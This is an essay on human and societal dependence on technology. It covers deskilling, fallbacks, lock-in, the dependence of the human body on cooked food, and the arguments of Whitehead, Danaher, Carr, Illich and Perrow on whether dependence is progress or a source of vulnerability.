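# Dependence on technology: vulnerability, ordinary progress, and how to judge which dependencies matter

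## What it means to depend on a technology

A person or a society depends on a technology when losing it would leave them clearly worse off because no adequate substitute is ready. The technology may be as old as fire or writing, or as recent as electronic payment. "Technology" here means, as in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Technology*, all the fabricated means people use for practical ends, together with the ways of thinking that produce them. In that sense, nearly everyone depends on some technology, and most people depend on a great many.

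People have long argued about whether this is a bad thing. Plato recorded a warning that writing would weaken memory. Francis Bacon's *New Atlantis* (1627) presented technology as the road to human flourishing, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that favourable view lasted well into the nineteenth century. Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872) marks a change in attitude. It imagines a country that bans all machines, and puts to death anyone who owns one, for fear that steady improvement would produce a race of machines able to replace humankind. Most philosophers who wrote about technology over the next hundred years criticised it, though their successors have tended to be more neutral. The argument is difficult partly because people use the word "dependence" for several different things.

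### Use and dependence

Two drivers may use satellite navigation on the same trips to unfamiliar towns and follow it equally closely, even though only one of them depends on it. That driver has never learned to read a map, while the other can read one and keeps a road atlas in the car. An observer could ride with both of them for a year and see no difference until the device failed. If a journey takes 40 minutes with the device, 50 with the atlas, and two hours by guesswork and asking at petrol stations, the failure delays the map-reader by ten minutes and the dependent driver by 80.

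How much a driver depends on a navigation device is determined by whether they have another way to find the route, and skill is only part of that. Someone who can read a map but left the atlas at home is nearly as lost as someone who can't read one, while a driver with no sense of direction may be safe with a good navigator in the passenger seat. The stakes matter too. An eighty-minute delay spoils a tourist's afternoon, but in an ambulance it may kill the patient.

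The political scientist David Baldwin (1980), in *Interdependence and power*, traced two meanings of "dependence" through several centuries of English. In one, a thing varies with something else, as a picnic depends on the weather. In the other, someone relies on a thing to meet a need and would find it hard to do without. Baldwin noted that the *Oxford English Dictionary* quotes a seventeenth-century writer worried about dependence on foreign countries for hemp, an example of the second meaning. He distinguished the two by how easily the parties could break the relationship. He added that the benefit of a relationship is its advantage over the likely alternative, so people can depend on something they dislike. For example, a commuter who hates driving still depends on a car if there is no bus.

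Baldwin took the sharpest version of this idea from the economist Albert Hirschman, who observed that a country's gain from trade equals the loss it would suffer if the trade stopped, so the gain is also a measure of dependence. This explains why complaints about dependence can sound ungrateful, since a tool that nobody would miss does little good. The driver's case complicates the idea. If she could read maps when she bought the device, it saved her ten minutes a trip. If she then forgets how, losing the device would add eighty. Hirschman's equation still holds on any given day, but her journey still takes 40 minutes, and her gain has grown only because her alternative has become worse.

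Frequency of use is therefore a poor measure of dependence. People who live below sea level behind a dike may never touch it or think about it, yet they depend on it almost completely. Archaeologists also have to distinguish use from dependence when they study stone tools. Shea (2017), in *Occasional, obligatory, and habitual stone tool use in hominin evolution*, argued against the long-standing assumption that early human ancestors could not live without these tools. On his reading, our ancestors used them regularly for more than a million years before depending on them. He interpreted the evidence from before 1.7 million years ago as occasional use, much like that of other primates, and the evidence from then until about 300,000 years ago as habitual use. He saw only the more recent evidence as obligatory use of the kind found among recent humans.

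Research on artificial intelligence often uses the word more loosely. *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors* (2026), a study of software engineers, defines dependence as the integration of a technology into routine practice because people find it useful, efficient or necessary, and distinguishes it from addiction, which involves compulsive use despite bad consequences. By that definition both drivers are dependent. The young adults interviewed for *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) combined constant use, efficiency, handing over tasks and loss of ability in their idea of dependence. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) repeats a more careful view from the earlier literature on technology addiction, that frequent use is a problem only if the person has lost control of it or it disrupts the rest of their life.

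A scale in *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the distinction between the two drivers. It grades conversations with the AI assistant Claude for "reliance and dependency". At the bottom, the assistant is one resource among many and the person functions normally without it. At the top, the person cannot get through the day without it. The scale rightly measures what would happen if the tool went away, but a transcript can show only what people write about their own helplessness, not how they would actually cope.

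### Four things the word covers

Dependence, as distinct from mere use, covers four situations that call for different remedies: a person's lost skill, a function that no human could ever perform unaided, a society's lack of substitutes, and reliance on a particular supplier.

In *How AI Threatens Human Freedom* (2025), Brian Patrick Green, who directs technology ethics at the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics in California, distinguishes deskilling from dependency. Deskilling happens when a machine takes over a person's job and the person loses the skill for it. Dependency, in Green's sense, arises when a machine does something no human has ever been able to do. Nobody has lost a skill, and human power has grown, but the job does not get done without the machine. Kidney dialysis is a clear example outside computing. No one ever had the skill of filtering blood by hand, so patients have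 no skill to relearn or keep in practice. Their only protections are spare machines, reliable power and perhaps a transplant.

Green's "dependency" is narrower than dependence as defined above. The driver who has forgotten how to read a map is deskilled in his terms, and if she has no other way to find the town, she is also dependent in the ordinary sense. A person can be deskilled without being dependent, for example if she forgets long division but has several calculators and a spouse who can do it. Green thinks gaining a new power is probably worth the dependency in most cases. He worries about a world in which people have lost the skills they had and also rely on machines for everything they never could do.

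Whether a society has substitutes for a technology is a separate question from what any one member can do without it. The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, in an essay from *The Atlantic* excerpted in Bownds (2025), *The Age of De-Skilling*, used the classic example of the pencil, which no single person knows how to make because it takes foresters, saw millers, miners, chemists and lacquerers. Every pencil user is therefore dependent, yet a society can go on making pencils as long as it keeps those trades. But a society can lose its substitutes without anyone choosing that outcome. One driver who throws away her atlas can borrow another. If all drivers throw theirs away, publishers stop printing them and highway authorities may see less reason to maintain signposts, so even a driver who kept up her map-reading loses most of what made it useful.

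Relying on a supplier also gives that supplier power. In *Power-Dependence Relations*, the sociologist Richard Emerson (1962) argued that one party's dependence on another rises with how much it wants what the other provides and falls with how easily it can get the same thing elsewhere. He claimed only the direction of these two effects and left how they combine to be found by observation. He then defined the power of A over B as equal to the dependence of B on A (Pab = Dba). Power in this sense is potential, so a supplier that has never raised a price or cut anyone off still has it, in proportion to what its customers would put up with before leaving.

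In Emerson's scheme, a customer can escape dependence on a supplier by wanting what it provides less or by finding other sources. He distinguished both from a third response, in which the weaker party changes its values until the stronger party's demands no longer hurt. For example, a customer who learns to like new terms of service no longer feels the discomfort, but the supplier has as much power as before.

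People can depend on a technology without depending on any one provider of it. Baldwin pointed out that a country that prospers by trade comes to depend on trade, but not necessarily on a particular product or partner. Similarly, the United States runs GPS, but the European Union, Russia and China run their own satellite navigation systems, so someone whose phone receives several of them depends on satellite navigation but not on the United States. A dialysis patient, by contrast, may depend on a single clinic because no other is within reach, even if the treatment is widely available elsewhere.

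The philosopher Jim Gerrie (2008), in *Three Species of Technological Dependency*, used the same phrase for the theory that features of technological practice keep people from judging it ethically at all. He found versions of this theory in three twentieth-century critics. Marshall McLuhan compared technology's hold on people to addiction, Herbert Marcuse to a bribe, and Jacques Ellul to a cult. People's willingness to criticise their tools is best kept separate from whether they could manage without them, since someone who takes insulin every day can still fiercely criticise the company that sells it.

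### Deskilling, fallback, reversibility and lock-in

Deskilling is the loss of a skill because a tool now does the task. It can happen to one person through lack of practice, or to a whole trade when newcomers never learn the skill. Beane, a researcher quoted in Communications of the ACM, fears the second because the AI systems that speed up senior engineers can also deprive younger workers of the chance to learn alongside them.

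A fallback is another way to perform a function, perhaps less well, when the usual technology fails. An atlas in the car is one. *Deskilling, AI and the questions we should be asking*, an article in the trade magazine Chief Learning Officer, gives another example, a surgeon's ability to finish an operation by hand if the surgical robot stops halfway.

Reversibility is the practical ability to give up or change a technology without more hardship or expense than people could bear. Bergen, who studied the burial of radioactive waste, split it into two abilities: to stop developing and deploying the technology, and to undo its unwanted effects. Hofbauer (2022), writing on proposals to cool the climate with particles in the upper atmosphere, defined it in nearly the same way. Reversibility differs from having a fallback. A diesel generator can keep a hospital running through a power cut, but the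 hospital still can't stop using electricity.

Lock-in occurs when past choices make it too hard to switch, even to something better. As Bergen explained the theory, a technology gets an early lead partly by accident, and each investment in it then makes further investment more attractive. Railway gauge is a simple example, since every mile of track and every wagon built to one width raises the cost of changing to another. Regulations, professional habits and institutional loyalties can also have this effect, so in principle a technology can become hard to abandon before anyone has built much of it.

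### Why dependence alone settles nothing

Two dependencies can be equally deep, in the sense that neither has a substitute, and still deserve different responses. A cinema and an intensive-care ward both stop without electricity, but a power failure can kill patients in the ward, while the cinema only has to refund some tickets.

The chance of interruption matters as well as the harm. Suppose one town loses power on one day in a hundred and suffers one unit of harm each time, while another loses it on one day in ten thousand and suffers a hundred units. Multiplying chance by harm gives both towns the same average loss, 0.01 units a day, but few people would treat the two alike. People in the first town get plenty of practice and probably keep candles, while the second town may go a generation without a failure and then have one that nobody remembers how to handle. The average doesn't reflect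 this difference, and how much weight to give the rare disaster is partly a moral question.

That calculation leaves out the value of what people gave up. An interruption does harm only when the tool fails, but losing an ability that was worth having for its own sake is harmful even while the tool works perfectly. Sharma and colleagues gave an example of a loss they consider harmless: someone who has GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars has lost a skill without losing any power over their own life. They contrast this with skills that people need in order to see the world accurately, judge it by their own values and act on those judgements. Some users in their sample had the assistant write their romantic messages word for word, and some who had sent messages it drafted later regretted them, saying things like "it wasn't me", even though the assistant had done what they asked.

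The same study treats dependence as a warning sign rather than a harm in itself. Across 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, those that showed heavier reliance were also more likely to carry a risk of distorted beliefs, borrowed value judgements or actions out of line with the user's values. This is a correlation in data from one company's product, and an AI model graded the conversations. It is a reason to look more closely at heavy dependence on an assistant, but not to object to dependence on technologies like spectacles.

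### Four positions and what divides them

One view is that civilisation ordinarily advances through dependence. The best-known version comes from the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead, who wrote that progress consists in increasing the number of important operations people can perform without thinking about them (quoted in *To Think, or Not to Think*, 2014).

A second view is that dependence makes people vulnerable, because any tool they cannot do without can fail, or someone else can withhold it.

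A third view is that people can give up most skills without regret but should keep certain core capacities, such as reasoning or governing themselves, however reliable the tools become. Green tends toward this view when he accepts dependence on fire and electricity but rejects what he calls "intelligence dependency".

The last position accepts even deep dependence as long as people keep a practical way back.

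These positions overlap, and a sensible person might hold one about electricity and another about friendship. Much of the disagreement between them is factual. Deskilling is a small worry if unused skills return after a few days' practice, but a large one if they vanish or if a whole society can permanently lose a technique. Being able to give up a technology is reassuring only if the fallbacks work when they are needed. The good outcomes with writing and electricity are a reason for optimism about machines that take on parts of human judgement only if the cases are similar enough.

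Other disagreements would remain no matter how much evidence we had. People differ on whether an ability can be worth keeping when a machine does the job better, and on how much everyday convenience would justify a small chance of disaster. They also differ on whether one generation may give up a choice that the next might have wanted.

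## The case that dependence is ordinary progress

Whitehead's remark about doing important things without thinking, now quoted as a motto for automation, was about algebra and comes from a chapter on notation in his *An Introduction to Mathematics* (1911). He had just written out x + y = y + x in ordinary words to show how clumsy so simple an idea becomes without symbols. Symbols let the eye do almost mechanically what would otherwise take real mental effort. Whitehead then attacked the advice, popular in copy-books and speeches, that people should cultivate the habit of thinking about what they are doing. He compared acts of thought to cavalry charges, which are limited in number, require fresh horses, and should be saved for decisive moments.

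Whitehead's main example was the Arabic numerals. Before they arrived, multiplication was difficult, and even dividing one whole number by another took the highest mathematical talent. By 1911 a large part of the population of Western Europe could divide numbers of any size, and Whitehead thought that probably nothing in the modern world would have astonished an ancient Greek mathematician more. Nobody loses a skill in this example, because the numerals relieve the brain of unnecessary work but the schoolchild still does the division. A few pages later he came closer to describing deskilling when he wrote that mathematicians work with letters so much that they do very little arithmetic, and that many of them dislike it and aren't especially good at it. He didn't seem to mind, presumably because the letters let them prove things about all numbers at once.

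The philosopher John Danaher, in *Towards an Ethics of AI Assistants* (2018), turned Whitehead's passage into a five-step defence of software that searches, plans and schedules for its user:

1. Mental labour is difficult and limited, so thinking about trivial matters leaves less room for important ones.
2. It is good to have the time and ability to think the more important thoughts.
3. So it would be good to spend less mental labour on trivial matters and more on important ones.
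4. AI assistants reduce the mental labour people spend on trivial matters.
5. So it would be good to hand more mental operations over to AI assistants.

Danaher did not intend the argument to be formally valid. Its first three steps have nothing to do with AI, so a defender of pocket calculators could replace AI with calculators in the fourth. The argument is also more cautious than Whitehead's original. Whitehead wanted people to perform *important* operations, such as division, without thinking, while Danaher's version applies only to trivial ones. That makes it easier to accept, but it justifies less: it supports letting a machine sort receipts, while a defender of machine diagnosis would need Whitehead's bolder claim.

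### Cooking and the human body

Cooking may be the oldest example of beneficial dependence. In *Human Adaptation to the Control of Fire* (2010), the anthropologists Richard Wrangham and Rachel Carmody argued that humans are "biologically committed" to cooked food. Every other animal species studied does acceptably on a raw diet, but they knew of no case of people living on raw wild food for more than a few weeks.

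Cooking lets the small intestine absorb more of the starch and protein in food. When these are eaten raw, the small intestine digests only part of them. Bacteria in the large intestine ferment the rest, from which the body recovers about half the energy in the carbohydrate and none of the energy in the protein. In the experiments that Wrangham and Carmody reviewed, cooking raised the digestibility of starchy foods such as oats and potatoes by 12 to 35 per cent, and that of egg protein by 45 to 78 per cent. Human intestines are only about 60 per cent of the size expected for a primate of our weight, and our molars are small too. Gut tissue uses a lot of energy, so once our ancestors could rely on cooked food, natural selection would have favoured those with smaller guts.

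Evidence from people who avoid cooking supports the same conclusion. *Consequences of a long-term raw food diet on body weight and menstruation* (Koebnick and colleagues, 1999) surveyed 513 people in Germany whose diets were at least 70 per cent raw. Since starting the diet, the men had lost an average of 9.9 kilograms and the women 12. A quarter of the women were underweight, and about 30 per cent of those under 45 had partly or completely stopped menstruating. Wrangham and Carmody put that last figure at about half among women who ate only raw food, even though these women had blenders, cultivated fruit and supplies from all over the world, none of which a forager would have had.

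This was a questionnaire survey of people who had chosen an unusual diet, some of them perhaps to lose weight, so it can't isolate the effect of cooking. Some people also live for years without cooked food. Abraham, Trefflich and colleagues (2022), in *Nutritional Intake and Biomarker Status in Strict Raw Food Eaters*, examined 16 people who ate nothing heated above 42 °C. Nine had done so for ten years or more, and only three of the 16 were underweight. But the researchers recruited mainly at a raw-food fair, where they were unlikely to meet people who had tried the diet and given up. Half the group also had blood results suggesting a vitamin deficiency. The study shows that some people can live on raw food from modern shops, which is much easier than living on raw food in the wild.

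When this dependence began is far less certain. Wrangham and Carmody favoured *Homo erectus*, which appeared nearly two million years ago with smaller teeth, a larger brain and apparently a smaller gut than its predecessors. They added that a species that had become poor at climbing trees would have needed fire to keep predators away at night. But there is little archaeological evidence of fire from before about 400,000 years ago, and Wrangham (2017), in *Control of Fire in the Paleolithic*, conceded that no proposed date was satisfactory. *Correlates of Vocal Tract Evolution in Late Pliocene and Pleistocene Hominins* (2025) calls cooking by the earliest *Homo erectus* unlikely, since pounding, slicing or fermenting food could also have made large teeth and guts unnecessary. *A bioenergetic approach favors the preservation and protection of prey, not cooking* (2025) proposes that fire was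 first used to preserve and protect prey, partly because making a fire can take more energy than cooking gains.

Recent finds have pushed back the evidence for fire use, but they don't settle when people came to need it. *New evidence for Early Pleistocene use of fire at Wonderwerk Cave* (2026) reports burning in two very old layers of a South African cave, but concludes that early humans could probably only collect fire from natural, mostly seasonal blazes and keep it going until it went out. If fire was available only in some seasons, it is hard to see how early humans could have depended on cooked food all year. The earliest known site where people made fire themselves is Barnham in eastern England, which is about 400,000 years old, some 350,000 years older than the previous record, according to the Associated Press' *Humans were making fire 350,000 years earlier than previously thought,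 study finds* (2025).

The dating dispute matters less to the argument about dependence than it does to archaeologists, because few of them doubt that people rely on cooking now. This dependence brought a benefit, since cooked food yields more energy and a body adapted to it uses less energy on digestion. Hardly anyone regards the dependence as a human weakness, even though most people would die if they had to live on raw wild food. But evolution favours whatever leaves more descendants, which isn't always what makes their lives better. People also adapted to cooking over a very long time, and nobody had to decide whether the exchange was worthwhile. The example shows that a dependence can be deep, permanent and beneficial, but it gives little help in predicting which new ones will be.

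People can also depend on fire without being able to make it. According to *Use it or lose it* (2025), several human groups have lost that ability in the last few hundred years, despite having elaborate ways of passing skills between generations. Such a group can still cook if it keeps its embers burning or gets fire from its neighbours.

### The division of labour

Most people depend on others for nearly everything they use. In *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), Adam Smith described a small pin factory where ten workers, by dividing the steps among themselves, could make more than 48,000 pins a day, or 4,800 each. He thought that an untrained worker alone could not have made twenty a day, and perhaps not even one. Smith also described an ordinary labourer's coat, which required the work of shepherds, wool-combers, dyers, spinners, weavers, sailors and many others. The labourer could not have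 made the coat alone, and he was better clothed because he depended on these workers.

Smith gave three reasons for the gain: workers become more dexterous when they repeat one task, they waste no time switching between tasks, and they are more likely to invent machines for work they know well. Specialization extends Whitehead's argument to society as a whole. If everyone baked their own bread and wove their own cloth, few people would have time for mathematics. An objection to dependence as such would therefore apply to relying on bakers as well as calculators.

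Smith also saw harm in specialisation. Later in the same book he wrote that a man who spends his life on a few simple operations has no occasion to use his mind, and generally becomes as stupid and ignorant as a human being can be. He wanted the state to support schooling for the common people, and did not propose abandoning the division of labour. He was objecting to narrow work, and relying on a baker doesn't make anyone's work narrower. But the two are connected, because philosophers have time to think under the same specialisation that keeps pin-makers sharpening points all day.

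### Tools as parts of the mind

A more radical defence is that using a tool may not always count as relying on something outside oneself. In "The Extended Mind" (1998), the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagined two people going to the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that it is on 53rd Street. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in his notebook. Clark and Chalmers argued that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, and is therefore part of his mind. Otto always has it with him, can consult it easily, trusts what it contains and wrote the entry because he had accepted it as true. A reference book that someone opens once a year would not meet these conditions.

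If Clark and Chalmers are right, asking how well Otto would remember without his notebook is like asking how well Inga would remember without part of her brain. Both would do badly, but we wouldn't normally call Inga dependent on her brain. Critics, notably Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa, replied that a tool can be closely connected to someone's thinking without being part of it. The thesis also makes losing a tool more serious. On this view, anyone who steals Otto's notebook, or secretly changes an address in it, damages his mind. Clark and Chalmers accepted that interfering with a person's surroundings may sometimes be as serious as interfering with the person.

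Danaher used a milder version of the idea, that thinking is spread across brain, body and surroundings. He thought it was broadly right, though open to legitimate criticism in its details. His example was doing a sum on paper. The person does better with paper than without it, but also does something different, writing and rearranging visible digits instead of holding numbers in their head. So a tool takes over part of a task, changes what is left, and makes new tasks possible, such as calculations too long for anyone's memory. Whether the tool has been good for its user depends on everything that changed, including any skill that declined.

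### The argument from failed alarms

Writing is the standard example of such a change. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells how the Egyptian god Theuth presented writing to King Thamus as an aid to memory. The king answered that people who trust written marks would stop using their own memories. They would read a great deal without being taught, and so would seem wise while remaining mostly ignorant. Writing went on to preserve ideas for centuries and let strangers criticise and build on them. Defenders of new technology often cite the passage to suggest that if such an intelligent warning about such a valuable invention was mistaken, we should not worry too much about similar warnings now.

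But Thamus may have been right about memory. People who can look up a poem have less reason to learn it by heart, and most modern readers would probably do badly against a trained reciter from an oral culture. His mistake was to treat that loss as decisive. The example helps the defenders of dependence more if the loss was real, because it then shows that people can lose an ability and still come out far ahead. It also shows why early critics may go wrong even when they observe accurately, since they can see students stop memorising long before they can see benefits of writing such as libraries.

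Danaher accepted that writing was worth its drawbacks but denied that this answers today's critics. Tools differ in how they change people's thinking, so the success of writing doesn't show that an AI assistant will succeed, and mentioning Plato doesn't answer a specific criticism. Danaher also argued that the warning about writing seems foolish only in hindsight, because we now know what writing made possible. With a new technology, we have to make decisions while we know only some of its effects.

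Hindsight also affects which warnings people remember. In the 1920s several doctors and scientists warned that adding lead to petrol would poison the public. They were right, so people don't usually cite them as examples of foolish alarm. A fair test would count all the warnings about new technologies and measure how often each kind came true. Quoting the *Phaedrus* is no substitute for that test, but it does show that a warning that people will lose a skill is not enough to condemn a tool.

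### What people do with the effort they save

In *All Can Be Lost* (2013), the writer Nicholas Carr accepted much of Whitehead's case, agreeing that people had been handing chores to tools since the invention of the lever and the wheel, and that there is plenty of evidence they benefited. But he pointed out that Whitehead was writing when machines did distinct, repetitive jobs, such as weaving cloth or adding numbers. Software can also analyse and judge, which may leave its user entering data, watching the results and waiting for something to go wrong. Carr did not think this freed people for higher pursuits. He blamed what automation researchers call the "substitution myth", the belief that a machine can take over one part of a job and leave the rest unchanged.

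In *The Glass Cage*, Carr describes learning to drive a manual car as a teenager. He stalled at traffic lights at first, but with practice he could change gear without thinking, which is what Whitehead recommended. Two years after getting his licence he switched to an automatic, which freed his left foot and right hand. He felt liberated for a while, then bored, and eventually he missed the gears. His experience points to a gap in Danaher's five steps, because a tool can free some of a person's attention without giving them anything better to do with it. Changing gear already took Carr no thought, and the automatic took away the activity itself, along with the pleasure of doing it well.

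Carr had a more serious objection, which Danaher called the degeneration argument. If relying on machines weakens people's ability to think, they will have less mental capacity for important matters, however much time they save. Carr supported this with experiments in which people learned more when they did the mental work themselves. Danaher accepted that such a decline was plausible but denied that it was necessarily bad, because the lost ability may not matter much and losing it may be part of a change for the better.

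Danaher gave his own finances as an example. He found budgeting mind-numbingly boring and had failed several times to keep track of his spending. Then his bank introduced software that sorted his purchases, displayed them in charts and suggested ways to save. He stopped trying to keep a running total in his head, and no doubt became worse at it, but he knew more about where his money went and saved more each month. This is a convincing example of a local loss that brings an overall gain. But by his own account Danaher had little budgeting skill to lose, and the case would be harder to make for a careful bookkeeper who let her judgement lapse.

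Danaher argued that Carr could turn examples of decline into a general objection only by showing that the damage spreads beyond the task a person hands over, or that it affects an ability so valuable that life would be much worse without it. Carr and others have tried to show that it spreads, arguing that the internet has already made people distractible and that relying on assistants would further weaken their capacity for sustained thought. Danaher took this seriously but still saw no decisive objection to using assistants. Thinking can be worth doing both for its own sake and for its results. He saw little to regret if someone dislikes a task, wants only the result, and has a tool that reliably provides it.

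Danaher added that some people already have no attention to spare. He cited research by Sendhil Mullainathan and Eldar Shafir suggesting that a shortage of money or time absorbs people's attention and lowers their performance on other mental tasks. A parent juggling overdue bills might think better if software handled some of the paperwork. Unlike the teenage Carr, who exchanged an absorbing task for boredom, the parent would exchange worry for a chance to think about something else. Attempts to repeat experiments on scarcity have had mixed results, so the size of this benefit is uncertain.

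Danaher is more convincing than Carr on whether decline is always bad. But Carr is right that saved effort doesn't automatically go into better thinking, and Danaher's budget doesn't show how often it does. Much of the case for dependence doesn't require it to. A washing machine is worth having even if its owner spends the free afternoon asleep. Whitehead's version holds only if people use some of the time for something more ambitious, because his claim is about how civilisation advances.

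### When to do without help

All this assumes that the tool keeps working. Danaher recognised that people who depend on a network of devices will suffer if it breaks down or they lose access to it, and that keeping some independent ability would protect them. Whether this is worth the effort depends on how likely a breakdown is and how much harm it would do. He thought that because complete disconnection is now fairly rare, preparing for it may be wasted effort.

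For the drivers in the previous section, being able to read a map saves 70 minutes each time the navigation device fails. If keeping up the skill takes an hour of practice a year, and saving time is the only aim, the practice is worthwhile only if the device fails more than about six times in seven years. Most people could sensibly skip it, though an ambulance driver could not. Because the calculation treats each driver separately, it leaves out failures that affect everyone at once, when a person without the skill may find nobody nearby who has kept it up.

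Danaher, drawing on the philosopher Richard Heersmink, also argued that a world full of tools changes which abilities bring rewards. Someone may do well because she is expert at using AI systems, and could lose more by giving them up than she would gain in independence. This is a good reason for her to keep using them. But lock-in would feel the same to her, since every hour she spends becoming expert gives her more to lose by leaving.

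Danaher's practical advice was to be selective. He thought it "probably best to avoid AI assistance" when three things are true together:

- the task is valuable in itself;
- the resulting decline in ability is likely to be widespread;
- the practical benefits are slight.

Danaher suggested judging how widespread the decline will be by asking how large a part the task plays in a person's life and how much they might need to do it unaided. Budgeting was a small part of his own life, and nobody relied on him for financial guidance. Whether a task is valuable in itself depends partly on what the person finds rewarding and partly on their society's norms. Danaher wanted to go on reading philosophy and thinking critically about it himself, so he would need a large benefit in return for letting a machine do this for him.

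Because all three conditions must hold, the rule rejects very little. Suppose a student enjoys working out the arguments in her essays, and having an assistant write the essays for her would gradually weaken her reasoning in everything else she does. If the assistant also gets her much better marks, the benefit is no longer slight, and the rule gives her no reason to avoid it. Danaher might tell her to think carefully about the exchange, but someone who believes people should keep the ability to reason for themselves, whatever the benefit of giving it up, would tell her to refuse.

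## The case that dependence makes people vulnerable

Danaher's advice to be selective assumes that people can decide, task by task, whether to use a tool. Often they can at first, but they later lose that choice. Someone who buys a car in a town with buses and corner shops can leave it at home, but her grandchildren may need one because they live four miles from the nearest shop, on a road with no pavement. Critics of dependence want to know how that choice disappeared. They also worry that a tool people can't do without may break down, or that whoever controls it may take it away.

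### How a convenience becomes a necessity

In his *Discourse on the Origin of Inequality* (1755), Jean-Jacques Rousseau supposed that early families used their spare time to make themselves comfortable. In his account, they soon got used to these comforts and stopped enjoying them, but had come to need them. Losing the comforts then caused more pain than having them had given pleasure.

Rousseau was describing a change in people, but cars change the town too. Suppose a woman travels to work by bus in 35 minutes, then buys a car that gets her there in 15. At this stage the car is a convenience, because if it breaks down, she can catch the bus and lose 20 minutes.

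Next, she and her neighbours stop using the bus. A service that costs £1,000 a day to run and carries 500 passengers breaks even at a fare of £2. If 100 of them switch to cars, the other 400 have to pay £2.50 or put up with fewer buses, and either change gives some of them a reason to buy cars as well. Eventually the company closes the route, which leaves everyone without a bus, including people who are too young, too old or too poor to drive.

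In the last stage, people rebuild the town around the car. The woman's employer moves to a business park ten miles away, because land is cheap there and all the staff drive. Her trip now takes 25 minutes by car and would take more than three hours on foot. Hirschman measures the gain from a thing by what a person would lose without it. By that measure, her gain from the car has grown from 20 minutes a trip to nearly three hours, even though she spends longer getting to work than when she first bought the car.

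Nobody in this story chooses the result, even though everyone acts sensibly. But not every tool goes through all four stages. Most people who own calculators have stopped doing long division, but they can still buy pencils and paper, and society hasn't changed in a way that stops written arithmetic from working.

### Illich on medicine and cars

Ivan Illich, an Austrian-born priest and social critic, put this kind of change at the centre of his attack on industrial society. In *Tools for Conviviality* (1973), he argued that an enterprise that grows past a certain point first defeats its own purpose and then threatens society. Medicine, in his account, crossed two thresholds. Around 1913, a patient with one of the standard diseases began to have a better than even chance of effective treatment from a trained doctor. By the mid-1950s, medicine was also creating new kinds of illness, such as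 drug-resistant infections. Professionals had meanwhile taken over the care of the sick and dying, and mothers, aunts and friends found it almost impossible to provide that care themselves.

Illich went on to call professional medicine a major threat to health. That claim looks much weaker now, because the age-adjusted American death rate from heart disease has fallen by about two-thirds since 1970, partly thanks to drugs and hospital treatment. He also counted lives prolonged by kidney machines among medicine's harms, though many of those patients presumably wanted the treatment. His point about the aunts is harder to dismiss, because relatives can lose the ability to care for someone even when the hospital does it better.

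He applied the same pattern to transport in *Energy and Equity* (1973). He thought motors improve the conditions for social progress up to a point, beyond which more energy means less equality. He put the threshold for traffic at 15 miles per hour. People on foot are more or less equal, and can set off in any direction at three or four miles per hour. Once vehicles went much faster, they took over the roads, got in the way of anyone moving under their own power, and turned people into "captive consumers" of transport.

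Illich called this a radical monopoly, in which one type of product crowds out every other way of meeting a need, including what people could do for themselves. Unlike an ordinary monopoly, it can exist even when many companies compete. A town may have thirty makes of car on sale and still have no practical way for residents to walk to work.

Illich's best-known calculation, which a cycling blog reposted as *Bicycles and Cars* (2013), suggests that cars are slower than they look. He estimated that the typical American man spent 1,600 hours a year driving his car, parking it and earning the money to pay for it, and travelled 7,500 miles. Dividing the miles by the hours gives 4.7 miles per hour, not much faster than walking.

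The answer depends heavily on wages. Suppose the man spent 400 of those hours in or around the car and 1,200 earning the money for it. Someone paid twice as much would need to work only 600 hours, and his effective speed would rise to 7.5 miles per hour. On half the wage, it would fall to 2.7, which is slower than walking. This supports Illich's claim that fast transport favours the rich. But an average over the year leaves out the value of speed in an emergency, when a man can drive his wife to hospital at 50 miles per hour however long he worked to pay for the car.

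A single speed limit for all transport is hard to believe in, because the type of vehicle matters more than Illich thought. Tokyo's trains run far faster than 15 miles per hour, yet millions of people walk to the station. Cars crowd out walkers largely because they take up so much room. The idea of radical monopoly still holds without the speed limit, since it requires only that a tool has removed its alternatives.

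### How failures spread

When a town has been rebuilt around one tool, many activities stop if the tool does. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), which deals mainly with nuclear plants, chemical works, aircraft and ships, the sociologist Charles Perrow studied how failures spread. In his terms, a system has complex interactions if its parts can affect one another in ways its designers did not plan and its operators cannot easily see. It is tightly coupled if each step follows quickly and rigidly from the last, with little slack and no substitutes except those designed in. Perrow argued that a system with both properties will eventually have a serious accident, however careful its staff are, which is why he called such accidents normal.

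His main case was the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. The pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped. Backup pumps started, but no water got through because workers had left valves closed after maintenance. A relief valve then stuck open, while a light in the control room made it appear shut. The operators thought the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency supply. None of these failures would have been disastrous alone, but together they melted part of the core.

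Perrow also gave a domestic example. Someone with a job interview locks himself out of his flat, with his car keys inside. He has lent his spare key to a friend, and his neighbour's car is out of order. The buses aren't running because of a labour dispute, and he can't get a taxi because the people who would have taken the bus want one too. The bus and the taxi had seemed to be separate fallbacks, but a single dispute took away both. In the same way, a power cut can disable both someone's lights and the card payment they were relying on to buy candles.

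Tight coupling is distinct from dependence, but it makes dependence more dangerous. A household that buys all its food depends entirely on shops, but if it keeps three weeks' supply in the cupboard, it can wait out a strike or look for another shop. It would have only until the next meal if the cupboard were empty. Firms often cut their stocks, which saves money as long as nothing goes wrong.

Perrow's conclusion has critics. Todd La Porte and his colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, studied air traffic control and aircraft carriers, which run complicated, fast-moving operations with very few serious accidents. They credited constant training, overlapping checks and a willingness to let junior staff halt an operation. A good record can't rule out a rare disaster, but Perrow's theory includes no estimate of how rare such disasters should be. The theory gives people more reason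 to expect surprising failures than frequent ones.

### When dependence blocks criticism

Some critics have argued that technology itself discourages objections like those the residents of the car town might have raised long before the last bus ran. Gerrie calls this "technological dependency". In his sense, someone might depend on a gadget she could easily throw away, because it never occurs to her to ask whether she should. He distinguishes dependency from determinism, which would leave no room for ethical judgement.

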